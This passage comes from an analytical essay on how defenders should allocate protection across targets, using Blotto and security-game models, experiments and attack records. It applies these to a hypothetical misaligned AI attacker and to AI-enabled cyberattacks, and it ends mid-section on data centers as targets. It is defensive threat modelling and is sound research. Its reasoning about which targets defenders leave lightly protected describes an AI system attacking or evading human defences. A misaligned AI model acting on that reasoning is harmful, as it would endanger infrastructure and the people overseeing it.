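| Attacker | Defender | Targets left bare |
|---|---|---|
| One strike, sees the defenses | A divisible budget of 2 | 20 and 10 |
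| One strike, knows the odds | One guard | 20 and 10 |
| Five strikes, one per target | One guard | 60, 40, 20 and 10 |
| 50 divisible units, sees the allocation | 100 divisible units | 40, 20 and 10 |
| One team worth 50 units, knows the odds | Two teams worth 50 units each | 10 |
| 50 divisible units, knows only the odds | 100 divisible units | None |

Even when the attacker hits all five targets, a defender with a single guard does best to place it at the most valuable one, so striking many targets is not enough to make the defender cover them all. It also matters whether the attacker can see the allocation. If it can, the defender does best to hold two targets firmly and give up the other three.

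The two rows with forces of 100 and 50 and a hidden placement differ only in whether the sides can divide their forces. If they can't, and a defending team always holds off one attacking team, the game is the earlier one with two guards against one strike. The defender loses 19.7 on average and ignores the target worth 10. If the attacker can divide his force finely, he can threaten several targets at once, which raises his winnings to between 51.2 and 57.5.

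The first unit sent to a target must also be as useful as any other. If either side faces a fixed cost at each site, small forces achieve nothing, and low-value targets may again be worth ignoring. A running cost per unit is easier to handle. Pollatos and Kontogiannis (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games*, cite a 2025 paper in which Kaźmierowski showed how to convert a Blotto game with such costs into an ordinary one with an extra target.

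A misaligned AI limited mainly by computing power might be able to split its effort finely among many targets, so a defender would have reason to protect even minor ones. If the AI instead needed a scarce form of access to attack each site, it would have only a few attempts, none of which it could split between targets. It would then make more sense for the defender to leave targets below some value unprotected.

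Even without a cut-off, low-value targets get little protection. The target worth 10 gets 4.3 of the 100 units on average, and on one day in ten it gets less than 0.9. The attacker wins it a quarter of the time, as often as he wins the top target, because he also sends less to it.

### Whole units and difficult computations

Real forces often come in whole units, such as patrols or vehicles, and the mathematics for whole units is less complete. Dziubiński (2025), in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, solved many of the remaining cases with equally valuable targets and unequal forces. For example, with five targets and 99 units on the stronger side, exact solutions now exist when the weaker side has up to 19 units or at least 38. Most cases between those limits remain open, because the weaker side is strong enough to win something but too weak for the General Lotto odds to fit its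 budget.

Computers can find exact equilibria without a formula when units can't be divided and both sides place the same value on each target. The number of possible allocations is enormous, but the computing time grows only moderately with the number of targets and units. As in the fast methods for scheduling guards, a program can work with the odds at each target instead of listing complete allocations.

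Divisible forces were harder to handle. Bichler and Ghosh published the first method that efficiently approximates an equilibrium for any two budgets and any set of shared values, including cases like the five targets that fail Perchet and colleagues' test. It can get as close to an equilibrium as the user wants, but under their bound on the running time, a result ten times as accurate could take roughly 100,000 times as long. When the targets pass the test, their other method finds an exact equilibrium in time proportional to the number of targets.

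They also warn against the common shortcut of dividing the force into very small whole units and solving that game instead. In their two-target example, one side can beat the resulting "equilibrium" by a twelfth of the total value, however small the units are. This happens because breaking each tie takes a full unit in the whole-unit game, while a side with divisible force can break several ties with very little extra force. A defender who uses this shortcut for a divisible force should therefore check the plan against an attacker who sends slightly more than each of the planned amounts.

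Games with more sides or more complicated payoffs are much harder to solve. Bichler and Ghosh (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values* that with many players who value the targets differently, even finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard, that is, at least as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game. Nobody knows a method for that problem that is always fast. The result holds even if each player has only three units. Pollatos and Kontogiannis show that the problem is hard with only five players if their budgets can be larger.

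They also prove that a two-sided game with only two targets can be PPAD-hard if it is not zero-sum and the payoff at each target rises in several steps as a side commits more force. A defender might face such payoffs if partial damage to a site matters and the attacker values that damage differently. These results concern the worst cases, and Pollatos and Kontogiannis give an efficient method for two-sided games whose departure from zero-sum has a simple enough structure. The standard game, with one attacker, one defender and shared values, is still easy to solve.

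## Allocating when the attacker's values are uncertain

In the earlier examples where the two sides valued the targets differently, the defender knew both sets of values. A real defender usually has to guess what the attacker wants. Bier and the economists Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson modeled this problem, assuming that the attacker sees the defenses but the defender doesn't know the attacker's values.

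### A defender who has to guess

The model has two sites. A successful attack on site *i* causes the defender a loss of *d*ᵢ and gives the attacker a gain of *a*ᵢ. The attacker knows *a*₁ and *a*₂, but the defender has only a probability distribution over them, which gives every combination a nonzero probability.

The defender spends first, and its spending determines *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chances that an attack on each site would succeed. Returns diminish, and no amount of money makes a site perfectly safe. The attacker then strikes the site where *a*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ is larger. The defender's expected loss is therefore

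(chance that *a*₁*p*₁ > *a*₂*p*₂) × *d*₁*p*₁ + (chance that *a*₂*p*₂ > *a*₁*p*₁) × *d*₂*p*₂.

Protecting site 1 lowers *p*₁, so attacks there fail more often, but it also makes the attacker more likely to choose site 2. Because the defender is uncertain about the attacker's values, this likelihood rises gradually as protection increases. If the defender knew those values, it would jump at the level of protection where the attacker switches sites.

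Suppose the defender believes the chance of a strike at each site is proportional to the expected loss from a strike there. A defender might believe this if it thinks the attacker's values are probably similar to its own but could be very different. If the expected loss is 60 at one site and 20 at the other, the defender believes there is a three in four chance that the attacker will choose the first site.

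### How a site can be too secure

Suppose one site is worth 100 and the defender cannot protect it. Another is worth 60, and the defender can protect it as heavily as it likes for free.

| Chance that an attack on the site worth 60 succeeds | Chance that the attacker goes there | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37.5% | 85.0 |
| 69% | 29% | 82.8 |
| 33% | 17% | 86.7 |
| 0% | 0% | 100 |

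A little protection at the lesser site helps, because the attacker still often goes there and now sometimes fails, but too much sends him to the site worth 100, where he always succeeds. In this example, extra protection starts to do harm once the expected loss from a strike at the lesser site falls below 41% of the expected loss from a strike at the other site.

A defender can also overprotect the most valuable site. If the site worth 100 is perfectly safe and the one worth 60 is undefended, the defender loses 60. An allocation that let a quarter of attacks on the top site succeed would reduce the loss to 49.7. Bier points out that occasional small or moderate attacks can therefore be a sign that a defensive strategy is working.

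She also imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but is affordable only for those with more than 100 stories. If attackers moved to buildings with 99 stories, the owners of the tallest buildings would benefit and society would gain very little.

Deflection matters less if the attacker might give up altogether. Bier adds an opportunity cost to the model, meaning what the attacker sacrifices by attacking, such as foreign aid or safety from retaliation. As the opportunity cost rises from a low level, protection becomes more valuable because it can now deter some attacks. Once the opportunity cost is high, attacks are so unlikely that the defender should spend less as it rises further.

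### Bare sites that the attacker still strikes

When the defender knows the attacker's values, it leaves a target undefended only if the target is worth less to the attacker than the cut-off, so the attacker never strikes it. If the defender is unsure of those values, the attacker may strike an undefended target.

Suppose a defender has a budget of 1 to protect two sites worth 100 and 20, with the same success curve as before, e^(−*x*). The best plan spends the whole budget on the first site, which reduces the expected loss from a strike there to 36.8. The attacker strikes the undefended second site 35% of the time, but moving a tenth of the budget there would raise the defender's expected loss from 30.9 to 33.7.

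Mathews and Lowenberg (2012), in *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts...*, give an example in which a state can leave the site it values more undefended. The state values two sites at 1 and 0.8. It doesn't know how much the terrorist values the second site relative to the first, but considers every ratio up to some limit equally likely. If the limit is 1, so that the terrorist never prefers the second site, the state buys 1.12 units of security for the first and 0.46 for the second. If the limit is 20, it buys none for the first and 0.96 for the second, and the terrorist still strikes the first site 9.4% of the time.

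In both kinds of model, the attacker sees the defenses and strikes at most once, so the difference comes entirely from what the defender knows about the attacker's values. A defender who knows those values can be sure that the attacker will ignore an undefended target, while one who is unsure can only judge that a strike there is too unlikely to justify defending it.

A defender that protects both sites can still steer the attacker to some extent. *A sequentially variant Blotto game with one-sided and incomplete information* (2024) finds that the attacker is then more likely to strike the site where the defender's expected loss is lower. Mathews and Lowenberg's example with a limit of 1 fits this pattern. The state's expected loss from a strike is 0.47 at the first site and 0.55 at the second, and the terrorist chooses the first about twice as often.

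This steering works only if the attacker can see the defenses, so the defender in Bier's model prefers to make them public. The defender could always announce the plan it would have used in secret, and it can often find a better one. Bier notes some exceptions, including that an attacker who doesn't know what the defender values may infer it from what is protected, and that some computer hackers prefer well-defended systems for the challenge.

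### Why separate owners spend too much

A central defender takes into account the attacks that protecting one site deflects to others, but a separate owner does not. Suppose ten owners each have a site worth 100 points, each unit of protection costs 12, and the attacker chooses among the sites by the same rule as before. An owner who buys a little protection saves 19 points per unit, 10 from attacks that fail and 9 from attacks that hit a neighbor instead. Each owner therefore gains by buying protection, although it saves the group only 10 points per unit, which is less than it costs.

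If all ten owners reason this way, they spend 55 points in total and reduce the expected loss from 100 to 63. Spending and expected loss then add up to 118. A central defender would leave all ten sites undefended, which would keep the total at 100.

Bier calls this a security race. It requires only that the owners care less about each other's losses than about their own, not that they want to harm each other. Agencies of one government can behave the same way. For example, an aviation agency may ignore the risk that its measures shift onto railways.

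*Defense against an opportunistic challenger* (2014) reaches a similar result for two defenders and a challenger who picks one of them after seeing their defenses. The defenders' race uses up much of the value of what they are protecting, and both expect to do better if they form an alliance. The economist Sanjeev Goyal likewise finds that letting each member of a network choose its own defense can make the group much worse off.

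Owners can also spend too little. Security software on one computer helps protect others from viruses, so each owner is tempted to rely on everyone else. A central defender can correct either mistake, but only if it considers all the sites together. Bier suggests that insurance could also partly correct them, since an insurer bears losses across many buildings and gains little when an attack merely moves from one to another.

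The ten bare sites also illustrate Bier's result for large numbers of targets. If the defender can't tell which of many similar sites the attacker prefers, each is too unlikely to be attacked to be worth protecting. If one site is clearly more likely to be attacked, the defender should treat it as the only one that matters. With enough targets, even a very valuable site may not be worth protecting unless the attacker is more likely to choose it than the others. Bier therefore recommends measures that make every attack harder or less attractive, such as better intelligence.

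### Ten airports and the wrong ranking

*Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* measures how much less effective protection is when the defender misjudges the attacker's ranking of targets. The study used the busiest airport in each of ten American urban areas and valued each by its departures in the year to June 2016. In its model, the defender always protects the busiest airports first, and protected airports cannot be disrupted. The attacker sees which airports are protected and disrupts one of the others.

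In the study, defensibility is the share of total departures that protection saves. The averages below cover ten plans, which protect one airport, two airports and so on up to all ten. If the attacker, like the defender, prefers the busiest airports, average defensibility is 11%. If the attacker instead chooses by the population of the surrounding city and the defender doesn't realize it, the average is about 5%.

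For example, a defender who can protect only one airport chooses Chicago's O'Hare, which has 375,000 departures a year. The attacker strikes Los Angeles, which has 248,000, whether or not O'Hare is protected, so the protection doesn't reduce the damage.

This attacker never does more damage than one who prefers the busiest airports, whichever of the ten plans the defender uses, so the fall from 11% to 5% doesn't mean that the defender loses more. The percentage falls partly because there is less damage to prevent.

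A better measure of the mistake is how many departures the defender could have saved by knowing the attacker's ranking. The defender would have protected Los Angeles, and the attacker would have moved to New York's LaGuardia, which has 166,000 departures. That would have saved 82,000 departures, the difference between the two airports.

Even a defender who knows the attacker's ranking can increase the loss by protecting targets in that order. If the defender also protected LaGuardia, the attacker would switch to O'Hare, and the loss would more than double. To get the loss below 166,000, the defender would have to protect the attacker's first four choices.

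### A 20% chance that the ranking is reversed

In the earlier example, the five targets are worth 100, 60, 40, 20 and 10, and the defender has a divisible budget of 2. If there is an 80% chance that the attacker shares these values and a 20% chance that it holds them in reverse, at 10, 20, 40, 60 and 100, the defender should allocate its budget exactly as it would if the attacker were certain to share its values.

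Under the leveled plan, an attacker who shares the defender's values causes an expected loss of 31.9, while one with the reversed ranking takes the undefended target worth 10. If the chance of a reversed ranking is 20%, the average loss is 27.5. Moving a little money to the undefended target would lower the average loss by 2.0 points per unit moved (20% of 10), but weakening the defense of the top three would raise it by 8.5 points per unit. With a 20% chance of reversal, moving money to lower-ranked targets is not worthwhile at any budget.

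| Chance that the ranking is reversed | Spending on the targets worth 100, 60 and 40 | Spending on the target worth 20 | Spending on the target worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.14, 0.63, 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.06, 0.55, 0.14 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 80% | 0.97, 0.46, 0.06 | 0 | 0.51 |

The defender should start reallocating money only when the chance of a reversed ranking exceeds about 52%. At 80%, a quarter of the budget goes to the target worth 10, but spending there should stay just below 0.511 units. With more protection there, the attacker would switch to the undefended target worth 20, and the expected loss from his strike would rise from 6 to 20.

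*On the Value of Terrorist's Private Information in Government's Defensive Resource Allocation*, by Nikoofal and Gümüs, finds a similar threshold for two sites and an attacker who may share the defender's values or hold them in reverse. The defender should always protect the site it values more. If the sites are worth 100 and 60, and the attacker is at least 44% likely to share the defender's values, the second site first gets money at the same budget as it would if the defender were certain.

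### Expected loss, the worst case and regret

A defender may assume that the attacker ranks the targets as the defender does when the attacker's ranking is actually the reverse. This mistake is unusually harmless, because the attacker most wants the targets whose loss would hurt the defender least. Wrongly believing that the attacker has no interest in a vital target is far more dangerous.

Suppose the fourth target would cost the defender 500 instead of 20, while the other four are unchanged. The attacker probably values it at only 20, but there is a 20% chance that he values it at 500. If the defender were sure of the lower figure, it would leave this target bare. The table compares that plan with three others:

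| Plan | Spending on the target worth 500 | Expected loss if he values it at 20 | Expected loss if he values it at 500 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume he values it at 20 | 0 | 31.9 | 500 | 125.5 |
| Minimize the average loss | 1.45 | 58.8 | 117.5 | 70.5 |
| Minimize the worst loss | 1.80 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 82.3 |
| Minimize the largest regret | 1.50 | 60.8 | 111.2 | 70.9 |

With a 20% chance that its main assumption is wrong, the defender now moves 72% of its budget to a target that would otherwise get nothing. The probability is the same as in the reversed ranking, so the difference comes from how much the defender would lose if the assumption were wrong.

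To minimize the worst loss, the defender allocates its defenses so that an attack on any defended target would cause the same expected loss, measured by its own values rather than the attacker's. The expected loss is then at most 82.3, whatever the attacker wants. If the attacker is probably uninterested in the vital target, however, the defender loses 82.3 on average, compared with 58.8 under the plan with the lowest average loss.

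A plan's regret is how much more it loses than the best plan the defender could have chosen knowing the attacker's values. In this example, the plan that minimizes the worst loss has a regret of 50 if the attacker values the target at 20. Spending 1.50 on the target limits the regret to 29 in both cases. On average, this plan does nearly as well as the one that uses the probabilities, and the defender doesn't need to know them. In *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty*, Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues propose using regret in place of the worst-case methods of earlier work on security games.

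In *A Unifying Methodology for Confronting Uncertainties in Security Games*, Nguyen notes that the choice between probabilistic and worst-case methods generally depends on how much data the defender has. A police force with years of records can estimate probabilities, but a defender without such records, as might be the case with a misaligned AI, would be inventing the probabilities. That defender has more reason to limit its regret or its worst loss.

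### What information is worth buying

Before paying for intelligence about the attacker's values, the defender should work out how much it would change the defense plan. If the defender could learn in advance whether the attacker wants the target worth 500, its average loss would fall from 70.5 to 42.0. Without this information, it would have to increase its budget by about 80% to do as well. In the previous example, however, learning in advance whether the attacker's ranking is reversed would save only 1.4 points. The defender should therefore look first for evidence that the attacker wants one of the targets the defender values most, especially a lightly protected one.

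The best allocation also depends on whether the attacker responds to defenses at all. Nikoofal and Gümüs compare a strategic attacker, who considers the defenses when choosing a target, with one who has already chosen. Leveling is the better plan against the first, and concentrated protection is better against the second, much as it is against an accident. Using either plan against the wrong attacker can lead to very large losses.

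In most of the numerical examples, learning which type of attacker the defender faced was more valuable than learning which target the second type preferred. The order could change if the attacker had probably already chosen and preferred the less valuable site. Both kinds of information had no value if the defender's beliefs already led it to the right plan, or if its budget was large enough to protect everything. Information was most valuable when the budget was intermediate.

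### Signs that the assumed ranking is wrong

Defenders can check their model against the judgment of people who study the attacker. In *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, Wang and Bier (2012) ask experts only to rank some of the targets, because intelligence analysts may find it hard to give numerical weights. A program then works out how much weight the attacker would have to put on each known attribute, such as population, to produce that ranking. It assigns any unexplained weight to an "unobserved attribute". If that weight is large, the defender's list of what the attacker cares about is probably missing something.

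The method was tested on ten American urban areas with two hypothetical experts. When the model included only property losses and population, 40% of the weight for one expert fell on the unobserved attribute. Adding air departures and bridge traffic reduced this to 18%. The first version had also given a lot of money to Philadelphia, which this expert considered the least attractive target, and only a modest amount to Houston, which the expert ranked fourth. For the other expert, the weight on the unobserved attribute fell only from 31% to 24%, so the model was probably still missing something. This method can show that a model doesn't match the experts' judgments, but not that the experts are right about the attacker.

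The attacker's behavior is more direct evidence of its values. Nikoofal and Gümüs note that attackers sometimes probe a system before a successful attack, especially in computer security, and that the defender can use these attempts to update its beliefs. How much one attempt should change those beliefs depends on how certain the defender was before. Under the leveled plan for the five targets, an attacker who shares the defender's values never strikes the target worth 10, so a single serious attempt there shows that the attacker doesn't share them.

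If the defender was already unsure of the attacker's values, one attempt is much weaker evidence that the ranking is wrong. In the example with sites worth 100 and 20, the undefended site attracts 35% of strikes even when the defender's beliefs are correct. Three strikes in a row there would happen only about 4% of the time under those beliefs, so they would be a good reason to reconsider the ranking.

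## Testing the predictions against experiments and recorded attacks

The models predict that attackers will respond to defenses, ignore targets below the cut-off, and strike the most valuable target less often than lesser ones in the attack set. Experiments can test these predictions directly because the researcher sets each target's value and knows its coverage. Recorded attacks have real stakes, but nobody knows exactly how much the attackers valued each target.

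### Players choosing among guarded gates

*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) describes an online game based on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Players chose one of eight gates to open, knowing that three had guards. For each gate, the screen showed the chance of a guard, the reward for success and the penalty for getting caught. One gate, for example, had a guard 59% of the time and offered a gain of 8 points or a loss of 3, so opening it was worth about 1.5 points on average. Between 80 and 91 people played each of 70 games, and players earned about $2 each.

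On average, 67% of players did not choose the gate a perfectly rational attacker would have chosen. Players picking at random would have missed it 87.5% of the time, so the players did use the numbers, but imprecisely. Some of their errors reduced their expected payoff only slightly, because a plan designed for a rational attacker makes several gates almost equally good to attack.

A quantal-response model describes this behavior. It assumes that people usually choose better options but sometimes make mistakes, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If *U*ᵢ is the attacker's expected gain at target *i*, then

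probability of attacking target *i* = e^(λ*U*ᵢ)/(sum of e^(λ*U*) over all targets).

When λ is 0, the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows, his choices become closer to perfectly rational. The λ fitted to Yang and colleagues' data was 0.55. At that level, a player facing two gates with expected gains of 3 and 2 points picks the better one 63% of the time.

Defense plans computed for this imperfect attacker did significantly better than plans for a rational one in six of the seven sets of rewards and penalties. The plans for a rational attacker did worse partly because some players liked gates with little protection, even when the reward was small. In a follow-up with 80 players, one gate gave the attacker only 1 point but cost the defender 9. More than 10% of players chose it when its coverage was 13% or 17%, and nobody did when a different plan raised its coverage to 35%.

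Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, improved the predictions by dropping the assumption that players calculate expected gains. In their model, a gate's appeal is a simple weighted sum:

appeal = −9.85 × coverage + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty,

where penalties are negative numbers. Appeal then replaces λ*U* in the quantal-response formula. Ten percentage points of extra coverage put players off as much as taking 2.7 points off the reward. This model's predictions fitted the players' choices in 51% of test games, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

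### What imperfect attackers do to the plan

We can apply these fitted models to the five targets worth 100, 60, 40, 20 and 10, where one guard covers the top three targets 61%, 35% and 3% of the time. Dividing the values by ten puts them on the scale of the experiments.

| Attacker | Share of strikes at the targets worth 100, 60, 40, 20 and 10 | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, both sides choosing at once | 19%, 32%, 48%, 0%, 0% | 38.7 |
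| Quantal response, λ = 0.55 | 28%, 28%, 28%, 10%, 6% | 35.2 |
| Weighted sum of coverage and reward | 1%, 4%, 45%, 29%, 20% | 27.4 |

The prediction that nobody strikes a target below the cut-off fails badly here. The two unguarded targets attract 16% of strikes in one fitted model and half in the other. But the defender still loses less than against a rational attacker, because the plan limits the average loss to 38.7 whichever target is attacked. Adjusting the plan to the quantal-response attacker would have the guard spend about two thirds of the time at the top target and one third at the next. This would lower the loss only from 35.2 to 34.7, and would raise it to 40 if the attacker turned out to be rational.

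Mistakes by the attacker are much more dangerous when the two sides value the targets differently. Suppose again that the defender would lose 500 if the target worth 20 to the attacker were hit. A rational attacker who knows the guard's odds never strikes it, but the quantal-response attacker does so 10% of the time, which raises the defender's expected loss to 83. With the weighted-sum attacker, it rises to 169. Defenders should therefore give some protection to any target whose loss would be ruinous, even if they are sure the attacker has little reason to want it.

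Experience reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their experiment with 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The unit members' choices gave a λ of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for ordinary online players. Plans based on the weighted sum still beat plans that assumed a rational attacker in all 22 sets of payoffs, and the difference was statistically significant in 19 of them.

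The weighted-sum plans had a smaller advantage over MATCH, a method that limits how much the defender can lose from an attacker's mistakes without predicting what those mistakes will be. Against online players, the weighted-sum plans did significantly better than MATCH in 13 of the 22 cases and significantly worse in one. Against the intelligence experts, they did significantly better in six and significantly worse in three. A defender with no data on its attacker therefore gives up less by using a method like MATCH than the results with online players suggest.

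Attackers may also care about the harm they do. Cui and John (2014), in *Empirical Comparisons of Descriptive Multi-objective Adversary Models in Stackelberg Security Games*, analyzed three experiments with more than 1,000 people and 25,000 games. In two of them, players' choices depended on the defender's payoffs, even after accounting for their own payoffs.

Researchers still use quantal response to plan defenses. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) applies it to deception and proves that a best plan always exists, without assuming how the attacker breaks ties. None of this work shows that real attackers behave like online players. Yang and colleagues warn that neither the laboratory conditions nor the players match a real security setting. Nguyen and colleagues chose payoffs for which the competing plans differed, so the gains may be smaller in a typical case.

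Defenders make mistakes too. In *BASCPS* (2020), 145 students each divided 24 units of defense among the links of several networks, playing ten rounds on each. On average, they put more units on the critical link as the rounds went on, so they had started by spreading their defenses too thinly. Bier's security race between separate owners also appeared in 2010 laboratory experiments by Cadigan and Schmitt, cited by Mathews and Lowenberg.

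### Hide-and-seek with unequal prizes

The players at the gates knew the odds before choosing. When both sides choose at the same time, the attacker should strike more valuable targets less often. Hide-and-seek games with unequal prizes test this prediction.

*How do people play against Nash opponents in games* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2008) uses a game in which a seeker and a hider each choose one of two locations. If they choose the same one, the seeker wins points from the hider, 1 at one location and 2 at the other. This is equivalent to one guard defending two targets worth 1 and 2, where the seeker is the attacker and the hider decides which target to leave exposed. In equilibrium, the attacker strikes the lesser target two thirds of the time, and the guard spends two thirds of the time at the greater one.

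Thirty students played 200 rounds each. After the first 23 rounds, the researchers secretly replaced each student's opponent with a computer playing the equilibrium strategy. In the last 100 rounds, attackers struck the lesser target 59% of the time on average, which is more than half, as predicted, but below the equilibrium rate of 67%. Defenders fit the prediction much less well, guarding the greater target only 41% of the time. Fourteen of the 15 defenders differed significantly from equilibrium, compared with six of the 15 attackers.

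The computer's strategy made both choices equally good on average, so these players lost nothing by departing from equilibrium. The experiment shows that people don't settle into equilibrium on their own, but it can't show how they would play against someone exploiting their errors. Rosenthal, Shachat and Walker, in *Hide and Seek in Arizona*, also found that people departed from equilibrium when they repeatedly played two versions of this kind of game.

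In both studies, players repeated their previous choice too often. Half of the 30 players in Shachat and Swarthout's experiment did so significantly more often than if they had chosen at random. This is a further reason to let a computer draw the guards' roster.

People playing only once are drawn much more strongly to the larger prize. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, studied a game in which one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. In equilibrium, the first player's odds depend only on the other player's payoffs, so he should try for each match half the time even if one has a larger prize. When one match paid four times as much as the other, 96% of people in his role tried for it.

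Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) found in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* that quantal response combined with dislike of risk explained results from a variety of these games very well. Allowing for mistakes therefore seems useful beyond the game with eight gates.

Language models make nearly the same choice as people. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave Goeree and Holt's game to six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When they reasoned before answering, they went for the largest prize in 95% to 99.7% of replies. In the other role, the models should have chosen the option with the large prize only 12.5% of the time. GPT-6 Luna chose it 23% of the time. Nemotron 3.5, a smaller open model, chose it 47% of the time, mainly because it nearly always picked whichever option was listed first.

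The models also failed to reliably follow the exact odds Foster gave them, but they followed those odds closely once they had a random-number tool. An AI attacker that can run a simple program would have such a tool, so a defender shouldn't count on the attacker being predictable. The models Foster tested were also not their developers' strongest, and the dollar prizes were hypothetical. A model's answers to such questions are weak evidence of what a misaligned AI would attack.

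### Poachers and terrorists

Poaching provides unusually detailed records of attacks. Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues, in *Making the most of Our Regrets*, used 2,352 attacks that rangers recorded in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park in 2012. They divided the park into 2,423 squares of one square kilometer and used each square's animal density as its value. They fitted the models to 80% of the attacks and tested them on the rest.

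The perfectly rational model predicted extremely poorly. The best model, a weighted sum that included distance from the park's entry points, scored 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same model without distance scored 0.67. The defender's list of values had left out the effort of reaching a target, which mattered to the attackers.

The rational model's failure is weaker evidence against it than it seems. The model identifies the best squares for a single poacher, but many poachers with different information and starting points will spread out even if each chooses sensibly. Rangers also record only the attacks they find, so a square with no recorded attacks may just have had few patrols.

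The best-known evidence on terrorism concerns the metal detectors that American airports introduced for all passengers in 1973. Mathews and Lowenberg summarize work by the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, who found that terrorists then turned from hijacking aircraft to kidnapping. Brandt and Sandler reported a similar shift in 2010. As governments defended official and military targets more successfully, terrorists increasingly attacked businesses and private individuals.

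These findings support the central assumption that attackers respond to defenses, and count against the alternative that attackers choose a target in advance and stick to it. But the findings don't show that terrorists choose the target with the highest expected gain, because a quantal-response attacker would also switch, though less completely, when one target became harder to attack.

A shift in the number of attacks also doesn't show whether the defender gained, because ten kidnappings may do less harm than one hijacking, or more. Other things changed over the same years, including the groups involved and their aims, so some of the shift may be unrelated to security. The metal detectors are the stronger case because they protected against one kind of attack and were introduced on a known date.

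### When a valuable target is rarely attacked

A defender can easily misread a long period without attacks on a valuable target. In the example with one guard and five targets, only about one in ten successful attacks hits the top target, so someone who saw only the successes might conclude that the attacker cared mostly about minor targets. If the defender then moved the guard away from the top target, the attacker would strike there and gain 100.

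An attacker with no interest in the top target could leave the same record as one deterred by its defenses. Attacks recorded while defenses stayed constant can't distinguish the two, because they differ only in what the attacker would do if the defenses changed. Comparing the target with similar but less protected ones helps, as does looking at what happened when protection changed for reasons unrelated to the threat. Failed attempts and signs of surveillance are also useful because they show interest that isn't visible from successful attacks alone.

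The same problem affects estimates of what security spending achieves. Mathews and Lowenberg cite a 2008 study by Sandler, Arce and Enders, which estimated that the rapid rise in counterterrorism spending in 2002 and 2003 returned only five to eight cents of benefit per dollar. Any such figure depends on an assumption about how many attacks would have happened without the spending. A low return could mean that the money went to the wrong places, or that the estimate missed attacks the spending deterred.

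### Why most small victims went unattacked

Cybercrime poses the opposite puzzle, because many poorly protected people never suffer a serious attack. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research offered an explanation in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). An attacker who faces millions of users can't tell in advance which are worth attacking, so an attack has to be profitable on average across everyone he tries. Many attacks aren't, even though some individual victims would be very profitable.

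Suppose one user in a hundred is worth 5,000 to an attacker and the others are worth nothing. Each attempt costs 100 in labor and succeeds one time in ten. If the attacker could identify the valuable users, each attempt on them would bring in 500 on average, so he would attack them all. If he can't, the average attempt brings in only 5, so he attacks no one, and the valuable users are safe only because he can't tell them from the rest.

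Unlike the cut-off for an attacker with a single strike, this one comes from the cost of an attempt, so it falls as attempts get cheaper. If software reduced that cost to 1, attacking everyone would make an average profit of 4 per attempt, and would still be profitable if only one attempt in 40 succeeded.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) that language models could bring about such a change. Tailored attacks used to require expensive skilled labor, so they were worthwhile only against valuable victims or very widely used software. If a model can do this work cheaply, many smaller victims become worth attacking, and the model can adjust each attack to what the victim has to lose. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) develops the same argument. The attacker it describes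 wants the largest total profit from many victims, not the greatest damage to one, so frequent failures hardly matter.

If attempts require few enough resources, the defender's problem also changes. Each target becomes a separate contest, as in Kovenock and Roberson's result for contests without budgets. Protecting one target no longer diverts the attacker to another, because the attacker would target both anyway. Measures that raise the resources needed for every attempt, or lower its chance of success, become more valuable, and leaving minor targets undefended becomes harder to justify.

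Some offensive resources remain scarce, however. In Axios' *The Big One*, Kevin Mandia, founder of the cybersecurity firm Mandiant, predicts that the largest AI-enabled attack will hit a few specific targets or one industry, arguing that it makes no sense to use up the best offensive resources on everything. Attacks that need few resources could therefore spread to small victims while the most capable ones stayed concentrated on valuable targets. Defenders would then need basic protection everywhere and a separate plan, with a cut-off, for the rarer attacks.

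### The attacks of autumn 2026

Recent reports fit part of this argument. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the center found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. A lower cost per attempt should lead to more frequent and persistent attacks of familiar kinds. The center also judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, so cheap, basic measures still worked.

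The FBI's warning of December 5, which Newsweek covered in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, is less clear evidence of attacks on small victims. The FBI described AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Attackers may be using AI to go after the most valuable targets, but critical infrastructure also includes many small operators, such as local water companies, so we can infer little about how valuable the individual victims were.

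To test Carlini and colleagues' prediction, researchers would need to compare the sizes of victims before and after the rise in attacks, allowing for changes in their defenses. A count of attacks doesn't show how large the victims were, and it may also rise because victims have become better at noticing and reporting attacks. Even good data on victims would cover attacks by people using AI, mostly for money or on behalf of a state. A misaligned AI might benefit from the same low cost per attempt but attack entirely different targets.

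## What data centers would be worth to a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI could want to use an asset, deny it to opponents, or threaten it to win concessions. Each aim gives a different ranking of targets, so a defender who considers only how much harm an attack would do will get the ranking right for at most one aim. The rankings differ especially for data centers, the buildings full of computers that run cloud services and AI, because the attacker itself would be running in some of them.

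### Three aims, three rankings

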